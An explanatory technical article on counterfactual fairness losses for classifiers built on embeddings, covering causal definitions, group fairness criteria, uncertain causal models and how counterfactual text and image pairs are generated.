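# Counterfactual fairness losses for classifiers built on embeddings

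## What a counterfactual fairness loss is

A counterfactual fairness loss is a term in a classifier's training objective. It penalizes the classifier for changing its output when a person's sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or religion, changes and everything the attribute does not cause stays the same. During training, the classifier processes an example and a constructed version in which the attribute differs, and the penalty grows with the difference between the two outputs. Most modern classifiers of text, images and sound work on embeddings, the vectors that an encoder network produces from the raw input. This affects both how the loss works and what it can achieve.

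*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxicity filter, a network trained on Wikipedia comments to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The network scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, though the sentences differ in only one word and neither is toxic. Words like "gay" occur relatively often in comments that human raters marked as toxic, so ordinary training favors a high weight on them because it lowers the error on the training data.

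A loss term can discourage this association by penalizing the gap between the two sentences' logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Here the logits are about +3.9 and −3.9, a gap of 7.8. After Garg and colleagues retrained the network with such a penalty, it gave both sentences a probability of 0.14. The sensitive attribute here is the group that a sentence mentions, which need not be the group its author belongs to.

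### From input to prediction

*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation that fits nearly all the classifiers in this field. An encoder f maps an input x to an embedding z = f(x). A classification head g, often only one or two layers deep, maps z to one logit per class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. The original network gave "Some people are gay" a 0.02 probability of being non-toxic, so if non-toxic is the correct label, the loss is 3.9. At a toxicity score of 0.14, the probability of non-toxic is 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15.

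The encoder may be frozen or fine-tuned. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) passed chest X-rays through three frozen encoders to get embeddings of 512 or 768 numbers per image, and trained only small heads on top. With a frozen encoder, a fairness loss can change how the head uses the embedding but not the embedding itself. With fine-tuning, the loss can change the embedding too.

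The simplest way to combine several kinds of input is to concatenate their vectors. *FAIR_XAI* (Chiang, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict depression from recorded interviews. It projects the output of a frozen text encoder to 256 numbers, uses small networks to reduce voice and face measurements to 128 numbers each, and joins the three vectors into one of 512. A two-layer head then produces two logits. A sensitive attribute can affect the decision through any of the three vectors, and editing only the transcript leaves the voice and face vectors unchanged.

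### The objective

The general form of the training objective is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{fairness}}$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much the fairness term counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, weight the two terms by (1 − λ) and λ instead. This amounts to a change of scale, so their λ of 0.5 corresponds to a weight of 1 in the formula above. They also point out the practical advantage that training needs the sensitive attribute to compute the penalty, but the finished classifier can make predictions without it. Methods that correct a model's predictions afterwards often need the attribute at that stage.

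A penalty discourages a behaviour without forbidding it. Suppose λ is 0.1, and some change to the weights would lower the classification loss by 0.05 while raising the fairness term by 0.4. The total falls by 0.01, so training favours the change. At λ = 0.2, the total would rise by 0.03. The formula sets no limit on the acceptable difference between pairs. For this reason, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They argue that a developer can relax such a requirement by lowering a coefficient, and that the change looks like routine tuning. They propose writing the permitted level into the problem as a constraint instead, but accept that a penalty may be the better choice where fairness is one aim among several.

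Researchers use the name "counterfactual fairness loss" for different penalties. Di Stefano and colleagues penalise the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the attribute while holding all the other recorded features fixed, including those that the attribute causes. The "counterfactual fairness" term of Chiang and colleagues penalises features that matter to the prediction and also correlate strongly with the sensitive attribute, and it uses no pairs. At both weights they tried, 0.1 and 0.5, their models ended up predicting "not depressed" for everyone. Accuracy was 0.696, because most participants were not depressed, and the gap in true positive rates was exactly zero. A pairing loss, which does compare the two members of a pair, has the same trivial solution because a constant output is identical for both, and only the classification term rules it out.

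### Counterfactual fairness as a definition

The definition that gives these losses their name comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction is fair to a person if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person had belonged to another demographic group. Write A for the sensitive attribute, X for the other observed features, U for unobserved background factors that none of the observed variables cause, and Ŷ for the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

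$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that A can take. The subscript A ← a′ means "had A been set to a′", and the x and a after the bar are the values of X and A that the person really has. What stands to the right of the bar is the same on both sides, and this makes the definition one about individuals: both sides concern a person who in fact has features x and attribute a. Only the left-hand part changes, and with it everything downstream of A. If sex affects a test score, the counterfactual person has a different test score as well. Computing that score takes a structural causal model, a graph of causes with an equation for each variable.

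Kusner and colleagues consider equal average effects insufficient because a predictor could discriminate strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half, and the average effect of A would still be zero. Their definition excludes such a predictor. However, it does not require accuracy, so the constant predictor satisfies it too.

We seldom have a trustworthy set of causal equations for a sentence or a photograph. Garg and colleagues therefore define fairness relative to a pair generator, a procedure that takes an example x and returns one or more altered versions x′. Their generator swaps identity words. The classifier f is fair with respect to a generator if |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most some tolerance ε for every example and every altered version. An example and its altered version form a counterfactual pair, and the pair gap is the measured difference in output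 across such pairs.

### Fairness between groups

An older family of fairness criteria compares rates between groups of real people, using their unedited data. The invented counts below describe a lender's decisions on 200 applicants. The positive outcome is repaying the loan, and the positive prediction is approval.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused | 10 | 4 |
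| Would default, approved | 10 | 24 |
| Would default, refused | 40 | 56 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 40 of 100 in group 1, so the approval rates differ by 0.10.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two criteria that take the true outcome into account, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that the same share of applicants who would repay get the loan in each group. That share is 40/50 = 0.8 in group 0 and 16/20 = 0.8 in group 1, so the gap is zero and equal opportunity holds. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Among applicants who would default, the lender approves 10/50 = 0.2 in group 0 and 24/80 = 0.3 in group 1, so equalized odds fails by 0.10.

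A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats this as essentially the same as the outcome being independent of the group once the score is known. For yes-or-no decisions, this independence means that predictive values are equal across groups. In the table, 40 of the 50 approved applicants in group 0 would repay, against 16 of 40 in group 1, a gap of 0.40. Among refused applicants, 40 of 50 in group 0 and 56 of 60 in group 1 would have defaulted, a gap of 0.13.

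The criteria conflict whenever the groups differ in how often the positive outcome occurs, as they do here (50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1). A perfect predictor would approve 50 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1, which satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 0.30. Hardt and colleagues raise this as one of their objections to demographic parity. An imperfect predictor faces another conflict. If its false positive rate in group 1 were cut to 0.2, equalized odds would hold, but a person approved in group 1 would still have only a 50% chance of repaying, compared with 80% in group 0.

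Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on how outcomes, predictions and group membership occur together. Nobody can tell from the table whether a particular refused applicant in group 1 would have received the loan as a member of group 0, and the answer could be completely different for two lenders with identical counts.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

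Withholding A from the classifier can introduce unfairness, as Kusner and colleagues show with an insurance example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other people. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone therefore charges that group more, even though it never uses race. In a linear model, adding race as an input fixes this, because a regression on colour and race together is equivalent to a regression on aggressiveness itself, which gives counterfactually fair prices.

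This problem generally arises when there are many features. Visits to one website may correlate only slightly with gender, but the many weak signals in a full browsing history together identify gender well. Hardt and colleagues call these "redundant encodings". A classifier without access to A can reconstruct it from the other features if doing so improves accuracy.

Embeddings contain many such encodings. Askari and Golnari trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from an embedding, on the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on the encoder, the probes reached 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. Results are similar for tabular data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.746 for recovering a person's sensitive attribute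 from a model's embeddings, even though the model was not given that person's attribute, and 0.783 for recovering it from the raw features. A failed probe is only weak evidence that an embedding does not encode an attribute. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) examines models trained to match images with text. Nearest-neighbour classifiers recovered race hardly better than chance for almost all of these models, and linear probes failed for some, but a small neural network still recovered it.

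There is some evidence that heads use the attributes an embedding contains, though an attribute's presence alone does not show this. When Askari and Golnari erased the demographic information that a linear model can recover, one encoder's gap in missed disease between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054. The erasure was far from complete, since a nonlinear probe on another encoder still identified sex almost perfectly, with a score of 0.994.

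In text, the nearest equivalent of omitting A is masking it. Garg and colleagues replaced every identity word on a list with a single placeholder, which guarantees equal scores for sentences that differ only in those words. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so the masked classifier flags both harmless sentences as toxic at the study's cut-off of 0.5. "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 because "Christian" was not on the list.

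### Three claims to keep apart

A developer who reports a low counterfactual fairness loss may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the pair gap is small, meaning the classifier gives nearly the same output to both members of the pairs that a particular generator made. Anyone with the pairs can check this by running the classifier on them.

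Counterfactual fairness under the true causal model is a stronger claim, because it also requires the pairs to be true counterfactuals under that model. Garg and colleagues mention the sentences "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". A generator that swaps single words turns the first into "Jews go to church". A classifier could give both sentences in that pair the same score and still score "Jews go to temple" differently because of the word "temple".

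Finally, the claim that a group gap is small concerns error rates or approval rates on unedited data, and neither of the other two claims establishes it. Garg and colleagues show why with a thought experiment in which the words for two groups appear in entirely different contexts. A classifier can be right in every context that occurs, and so satisfy equalized odds, while changing its answer whenever someone swaps the words. It is also possible for a classifier to give identical answers to every swapped pair but be right only in the contexts where one of the groups appears. The two measures also diverged in practice when Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, trained a hair-colour classifier on photographs of faces with a pairing loss. The share of decisions that changed when they edited the person's apparent sex fell from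 10.26% to 2.53%, but the equalized-odds gap between the sexes grew from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points.

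## Stating the causal assumptions

Whether two examples form a true counterfactual pair depends on which variables cause which, and a structural causal model makes these relationships explicit. Each equation in the model computes one observed variable from its direct causes and the background variables U. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows must not form loops. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following arrows.

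### Computing a counterfactual

Suppose that a sensitive attribute A, coded as 0 or 1, affects a test score X, and that U stands for everything else that affects the score:

$$X = 2A + U$$

A person has A = 1 and X = 5. To find the score this person would have had with A = 0, Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the background variables from the person's observed values (abduction). Since 5 = 2 + U, this person has U = 3.
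2. Set A to 0, overriding whatever normally determines it (action).
3. Recompute everything downstream of A with the same U (prediction). The counterfactual score is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

A predictor that outputs X gives 5 in the actual world and 3 in the counterfactual one, so it is unfair to this person. A predictor that outputs X − 2A gives 3 in both. In many models, the observed values do not determine U exactly, so abduction yields a probability distribution over U, and prediction yields a distribution over counterfactual scores.

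Changing A in the person's record but leaving the score at 5 would give a different answer, because someone with A = 0 and X = 5 has U = 5 and is therefore a different person. Kusner and colleagues use a nearly identical equation to show that a counterfactually fair predictor can treat two such people differently. Here, X − 2A is 3 for the original record and 5 for the altered one.

They also prove a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. Using only these variables is the simplest way to achieve counterfactual fairness. Setting A to a new value changes only A and its descendants, so all other variables, and any function of them, keep their values. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, X − 2A is counterfactually fair even though it uses both A and its descendant X, because the two influences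 cancel.

Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption for building a counterfactually fair predictor. At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed features that are not descendants of the protected attribute A, which requires a judgement about what A affects but no equations. At Level 2, the modeller postulates unobserved causes of the observed features and estimates them from the data. At Level 3, the modeller assumes fully deterministic equations, for instance with an additive error term, and uses each person's errors as inputs. If X = 2A + U, for example, the input is U = X − 2A.

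"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) tests three levels of causal assumptions on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance-exam scores. Level 1 left no usable inputs because the paper assumes that race and sex affect both. Level 2 used a postulated hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and Level 3 used what remained of each score after a regression on race and sex. The stronger assumptions of Level 3 reduced the root mean square error from 0.929 at Level 2 to 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model with all the features and 0.894 for one without race and sex.

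Level 1 is hard to apply to embeddings because an encoder usually computes every coordinate from the whole input. If A affects any part of a text or image, it is likely to affect all the coordinates. A pairing loss instead lets the head use descendants of A and trains it until their influence on the output roughly cancels.

### Why data cannot settle the model

Suppose X follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) in both groups. One model that fits is X = U, with U standard normal. Another is X = U when A = 0 and X = −U when A = 1. The standard normal distribution is symmetric around 0, so −U has the same distribution as U, and the two models imply the same distribution of the data.

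The two models can give different counterfactuals for the same person. For a person with A = 0 and X = 1.5, U is 1.5 under both models. Setting A to 1 gives a counterfactual X of 1.5 under the first model and −1.5 under the second. A predictor that outputs X is therefore counterfactually fair under the first model, but under the second its output for this person changes by 3.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives a more general version. Let X₀ and X₁ be the values X would take for the same person under A = 0 and A = 1. If A is independent of both, as in a randomised trial, the data determine the distribution of each but not their correlation ρ, because nobody observes both values for one person. In the standard normal case, someone with A = 0 and X = x has a counterfactual X₁ with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². The two models above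 correspond to ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. At ρ = 0, a person's actual score gives no information about the counterfactual one.

A randomised experiment would not help, since it also shows each person under only one value of A. Kusner and colleagues describe structural equations as "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures.

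Data can refute some causal hypotheses, however. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) returns to a well-known 1973 case in which the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of male and 34.6% of female applicants to its graduate school. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and within departments the rates did not differ significantly. If no hidden variable affects both the choice of department and admission, the hypothesis that sex has no direct effect on admission implies that admission is independent of sex within each department, which a statistical test can reject. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that there might be such a hidden variable, in which case comparing rates within departments can mislead. The paper develops a different test that allows for one. Passing either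 test shows only that the data are compatible with a fair process, since some unfair processes produce the same data.

The Berkeley case also calls for a value judgement. Sex influenced admission through the choice of department, and people disagree about whether that path is unfair. The main definition of counterfactual fairness counts every causal path from A as unfair, but path-specific versions exempt the paths that somebody has judged acceptable.

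### Working with an uncertain model

One response is to require fairness under several candidate models at once, but exact fairness soon becomes too demanding. In the standard normal example, a predictor that is fair under both ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 can depend only on |X|. If ρ = 0 is also a candidate, the predictor must be constant.

Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore permit a difference of up to ε. For each person and each candidate model j, they add the following penalty to the training loss:

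$$\mu_j = \max\{0,\; |f(x_{j,A \leftarrow a}, a) - f(x_{j,A \leftarrow a'}, a')| - \varepsilon\}$$

Here x with the subscript A ← a′ denotes the person's counterfactual features under model j. If f(x) = 0.2x and ε = 0.1, the person with X = 1.5 has no penalty under ρ = 1. Under ρ = −1 the outputs are 0.3 and −0.3, which differ by 0.6, so the penalty is 0.5. If a model gives a distribution of counterfactuals, a second tolerance, δ, sets how often the difference may exceed ε. Russell and colleagues chose the smallest penalty weight at which at least 95% of individuals met the condition under both of their candidate models.

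On the law-school data, prediction error rose as ε was tightened. On data about reoffending in Broward County, Florida, the classifiers still did much better than a constant prediction under strict settings. Averaging over the models was rejected because the averaged prediction could be badly unfair to a particular person under any or all of them. With text or images, each candidate model could become a separate pair generator. For example, one could change only religious identity words, and another could also change "temple" to "church".

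The method does not specify where the candidate models come from. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, where the paper appeared, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known models. *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) proposes having experts supply the models. The more cautious of its two procedures drops any feature that even one expert considers a descendant of A, which may leave no features to predict from.

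Algorithms can also learn part of the graph from data. They typically find a set of graphs that imply the same statistical independences but differ in the direction of some arrows. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to sort the features by whether they descend from A in all, only some, or none of these graphs. If nothing in the graph causes A, the partial graph is as good as the full one for this purpose. The method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection into the dataset. It is also of little use to a developer whose features are embedding coordinates that all descend from A.

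In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume that a hidden variable causes the sensitive attribute A and also influences the outcome. They estimate this variable from the observed features and the outcome. A penalty on its distance from a second hidden variable lets the developer trade accuracy for fairness. The lemma permits a predictor to use causes of A, because they are not its descendants. Kusner and colleagues point out that a predictor could then use the race of a person's mother, and say that one should normally treat such causes as sensitive too. Silva, one of those colleagues, later stressed that the definition does not require this, and that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement.

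Finally, researchers can report bounds instead of choosing a model. If ρ could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the expected counterfactual score of the person with X = 1.5 lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so the expected change in a predictor that outputs X lies between 0 and 3. A range this wide is not much use for certifying a classifier, but it accurately reflects what the data support.

### Selection into the dataset

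Many causal models in the fairness literature assume that A has no causes and that the background variables are independent of it. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that this amounts to treating A as if a randomised trial had assigned it. In the law-school example, it means that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and obtained grades distributed like those of the women who applied. Fawkes and colleagues find this implausible. For example, most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have been there if they had been born female.

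Sex at birth is close to random in the whole population, but the people in a dataset have usually been selected in some way. Fawkes and colleagues list three ways to justify the usual assumption. The dataset may cover everyone, as a census does. Selection may lack the problematic dependence on the attribute and the features, as in random sampling. Or the influences on selection may cancel exactly, which is hard to argue for in practice. They exclude race from this analysis because it correlates from birth with family education, wealth and neighbourhood.

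The popular Adult dataset of incomes, from the 1994 US census database, fails Fawkes and colleagues' test. It includes everyone in the census who meets certain conditions, such as working more than zero hours, so women who meet them have an inclusion probability of 1. Overall, men are about twice as likely as women to be in the dataset. For the usual models to give correct counterfactuals, each woman's probability of inclusion would have to be about twice as high had she been male. For the women already in the dataset, that would be a probability of about 2, which is impossible. A predictor that is counterfactually fair according to such a model still satisfies demographic parity on the data, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that this has no further causal meaning.

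They also give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who reaches the application stage despite it is probably exceptional, but the fitted model would treat them as average. Silva disagrees, and compares two candidates with the same score, of whom only the first has the disability. The first would have scored at least as high without it, and the second would have scored no higher with it. If a predictor increases with both the score a candidate would get with the disability and the score they would get without it, it therefore ranks the first candidate at least as high as the second.

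Silva's argument establishes the direction of the correction, but selection can still make the correction far too small. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, averaging 50 without the disability and 40 with it, and that only people who score above 60 apply. Applicants without the disability then average about 65 and those with it about 64. A model fitted to applicants would estimate that the disability lowers scores by about 1.5 points, when it lowers them by 10.

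### Graphs for texts and photographs

The variables so far could all be columns in a table. No single pixel in a photograph records a person's sex. A classifier receives only visible cues such as face shape, hair length, make-up and clothing, or written ones such as names and pronouns. If C stands for these cues, G for content that merely goes with A in the data, and U for everything else, such as lighting or phrasing, a simple graph is:

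$$A \rightarrow C \rightarrow X \rightarrow z \rightarrow \hat{Y}, \qquad G \rightarrow X, \qquad U \rightarrow X$$

The arrows from the input X to the embedding z and from z to the prediction are the encoder and the head, which the developer can run at will. The uncertainty is in how X was generated. Suppose that women appear in kitchens more often than men in a set of photographs. The photographs look the same whether the photographers staged the scenes that way or social roles led the women to spend more time in kitchens, but the correct counterfactual differs. In the first case, the kitchen is a correlated cue and should stay in place, while in the second it is a descendant of A and should change.

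In the toxicity filter, the attribute A is the identity word. If A is instead the author's group, it may influence dialect, subject and life history, and changing one word captures very little of that influence.

The counterfactual also depends on when the attribute changes. Changing a law-school applicant's sex at birth would alter their college grades too. Fawkes and colleagues consider an alternative in which sex changes only at the moment of application. The grades already exist by then, so the right counterfactual changes only the recorded sex. Editing a finished text or photograph is close to this second case.

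### Changing a category or changing a cue

Some scholars reject the idea of changing race while the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this idea misunderstands what race is. On the constructivist view, practices such as slavery, colonisation and segregation created racial categories, and these categories shape the meaning of a person's other traits, so two people who differ "only in race" are not otherwise identical. Treating race as an isolated cause means reducing it to signs such as skin colour or a name. Researchers can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race with audit studies, for example by sending employers comparable résumés with different names, but this does not address the objection.

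Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply this criticism to counterfactual fairness. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so for them there is no race to change. Constructivists hold that race involves relations of power, so one cannot vary it separately from them. The counterfactual best fits the view that race is a set of biological traits, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

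Kusner and colleagues anticipated this objection by treating setting the attribute A as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be feasible even though all of them together are not. An experiment that varies names intervenes on one aspect of race, how others perceive it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question whether this aspect can be isolated. If a prosecutor who perceives a defendant as Black also forms beliefs about the defendant's income or criminal record, those beliefs are part of the perception, and a study that holds them fixed removes part of the effect. A researcher may have good reason to hold them fixed, but that reason is a moral view about which differences justify different treatment.

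In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) defend causal models by describing race at two levels. They use the analogy of a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it does so because the object is crimson or because the object is red, since any shade of red has the same effect. Similarly, race can be a cause at a high level while names, schools and social relations constitute it at a lower one. Changing race therefore always means changing some of these constituents, and the researcher has to state which.

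A developer can check a classifier by swapping many different pairs of male and female names. If the swaps all shift a score by about the same amount, it makes sense to call this an effect of perceived sex. If one swap shifts it by 0.30 and the others by 0.01, the developer has mainly found an effect of one name.

A good defence of a pairing loss is that editing words or pixels is a well-defined intervention on content, whatever race and sex turn out to be. The developer can run both versions of a file through the same network and see both outputs, whereas an experiment on people reveals only one outcome for each person. But this defence doesn't establish what would have happened to the person if their race or sex had been different. The edited text still reflects any effect that the attribute had on schooling or career before somebody wrote it. The edit may also miss cues that matter. For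 example, a résumé classifier could ignore first names and still mark down graduates of Howard University, a historically Black institution.

### What to write down

Kasirzadeh and Smart provide a table of questions for anyone who uses counterfactuals in this way, mostly about the meaning of the categories. Together with the modelling problems above, they suggest that a practitioner should record:

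- what A refers to (the group a text mentions, the author's group, or the sex that viewers infer from a face), who assigned the categories, and what a single variable leaves out;
- which features A affects, so that they must change in the counterfactual, and which are correlated cues that must stay;
- whether the change happens at birth, with all its consequences, or only at the moment of the decision;
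- which paths from A to the prediction are acceptable, and who decided this;
- whether causes of A, such as a parent's race, are also sensitive, and which hidden common causes the model rules out;
- how the model carries an individual's background over to the counterfactual (the role of ρ above), which alternative models the developer tried, and what difference between outputs is tolerable;
- how examples entered the dataset, and why this selection does not invalidate the counterfactuals;
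- whether the chosen view of race or sex could itself harm the people whom the classifier is supposed to treat fairly.

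## Making counterfactual pairs of texts, images and embeddings

A causal model specifies which features should change along with the sensitive attribute. A pair generator has to make those changes in an actual sentence, photograph or embedding and leave everything else the same. The classifier can still use any traces of the attribute that the generator misses. The penalty also trains the classifier to ignore anything the generator changes unnecessarily, which may include information needed for classification.

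### Swapping words

The simplest generator replaces identity words from a list. Garg and colleagues used 50 terms, all but three of them single words. To measure the pair gap, they exchanged two terms wherever either occurred in a comment. They did this only for comments of up to ten words, because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts. For training, they replaced every identity word in a comment with another one at random. Both methods leave the rest of the comment unchanged, so anyone can see what the edit did.

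Word lists don't account for context, and they can be incomplete. *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) gives examples from an existing swapping method applied to short biographies. In one, "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another, Laura became Anthony, but "after teaching herself some Python" stayed unchanged because the list lacked "herself". If a classifier scores the original and swapped biographies differently, it may be reacting to these errors rather than to sex.

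Single swaps also produce mismatches such as the earlier "Jews go to church". Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, therefore swaps words both singly and in combination. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of words to swap. "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has four such words, which give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 altered versions. Lohia uses a parser to separate the two clauses and combines swaps only within a clause, which leaves 3 + 3 = 6 versions. A grammar checker and language models then remove unrealistic sentences. Some of the remaining versions change sex and religion together, so a pair gap on them cannot be attributed to either one alone.

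One of Lohia's extensions changes too much of the sentence. It also swaps some words that strongly influence the prediction for their antonyms, to find more sentences on which the classifier's output flips. For example, it changes "He is a polite white man" to "She is a rude black woman" and keeps the original label. A pairing loss applied to this pair would penalise a toxicity classifier for distinguishing "polite" from "rude".

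### Rewriting sentences with a language model

Tokpo and Calders instead train a model to write the counterfactual. The user supplies one word pair, such as "she" and "he". The system uses the embeddings of these words to learn to find other gendered words in a collection of texts, then generates a counterpart for each and makes the swaps. One language model then deletes words that are improbable in their new context, and another fills the gaps. The corrected sentences serve as training examples for the final text generator. This avoids compiling a list of word pairs by hand, but the automatic list contains errors, such as pairing "human" with "female" and "Jesus" with "Mary".

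In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the gender words in a sentence and then ask a larger language model to rephrase it with more context. They sample several rewrites and group those with the same meaning. They treat a sentence as uncertain if the probability is spread over many meanings, and discard the most uncertain sentences, for example the top 30%.

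They aim to fine-tune language models on varied and natural text. The method would need a change before it could supply pairs for a pairing loss, because it adds context to only one member of each pair. If "She is a nurse" becomes "He is a nurse who works nights at a busy city hospital", the outputs could differ because of the night shifts. A developer could avoid this by swapping the gender words in the long sentence back and pairing the two long versions.

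### Pairs whose correct labels differ

Even a fluent, minimal edit can produce a pair that should not get equal outputs. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult in internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. If one sentence is toxic and the other harmless, a classifier that gives both the same score must get one of them wrong. Missing the insult harms the group it targets. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that their ordinary classifier caught but a classifier with a strong pairing loss missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these comments had asymmetric counterfactuals.

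They also tried applying the pairing loss only to non-toxic comments, because swapping a word in a harmless comment usually gives another harmless comment, with exceptions such as "black power" and "white power". The larger problem was that the loss still strongly affected toxic comments, whose average pair gap fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the vectors for the identity words so similar that the network could hardly distinguish the groups in any comment, toxic or not. At a higher penalty weight, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary classifier.

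Another approach is to filter the pairs. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, keep an altered sentence x′ only if the language model GPT-2 finds it at least as probable as the original:

$$P(x') \ge P(x), \qquad \log P(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here x_i is the i-th word, so the model scores each word given the words before it. In a hateful post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, replacing "mexicans" with "Hispanics" preserves the attack, but replacing it with "women" makes little sense. A large drop in probability after a replacement suggests that the post relies on a stereotype about the original group. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) presents this kind of filter as a way to detect asymmetric counterfactuals.

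The evidence from human judgments for the filter is modest. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did the annotation themselves. They took 500 posts in which the original group was the most probable of the 77 on their list, hid the group's name, and tried to pick it from four options. They were right 75% of the time, so such posts tend to be specific to their target. But when they chose which of two swaps better preserved the hate speech, they agreed with the filter only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

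A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, so the filter will tend to drop swaps to rarely mentioned groups even in neutral sentences. In other tasks, the filter could remove the most useful pairs. If GPT-2 assigns "He is a nurse" a lower probability than "She is a nurse", the filter discards that swap, although a classifier of job applications should treat the two sentences alike.

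People can judge the pairs directly, but they need to be asked a precise question. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) has annotators rate how small the edit is and then decide whether both texts should have the same label. It instructs them to base the label decision only on whether it would cause harm if a classifier treated the texts differently. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), annotators found most of the generated pairs relevant to toxicity classification but disagreed substantially about which pairs require equal treatment. A majority vote hides this disagreement, so the individual votes are worth keeping.

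### Editing photographs

Older image generators often produced poor pictures or changed features other than the intended one. To build test pairs, Jung and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They gave it photographs from two face datasets, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse. The edit was supposed to change features such as the jawline and facial hair but preserve the person's identity and everything else. They called the resulting datasets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

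| | CelebA-CF | LFW-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 720 | 632 |
| Pairs kept after filtering | 230 | 144 |
| Sex correctly changed (second check) | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Other attributes kept (second check) | 96.0% | 93.8% |

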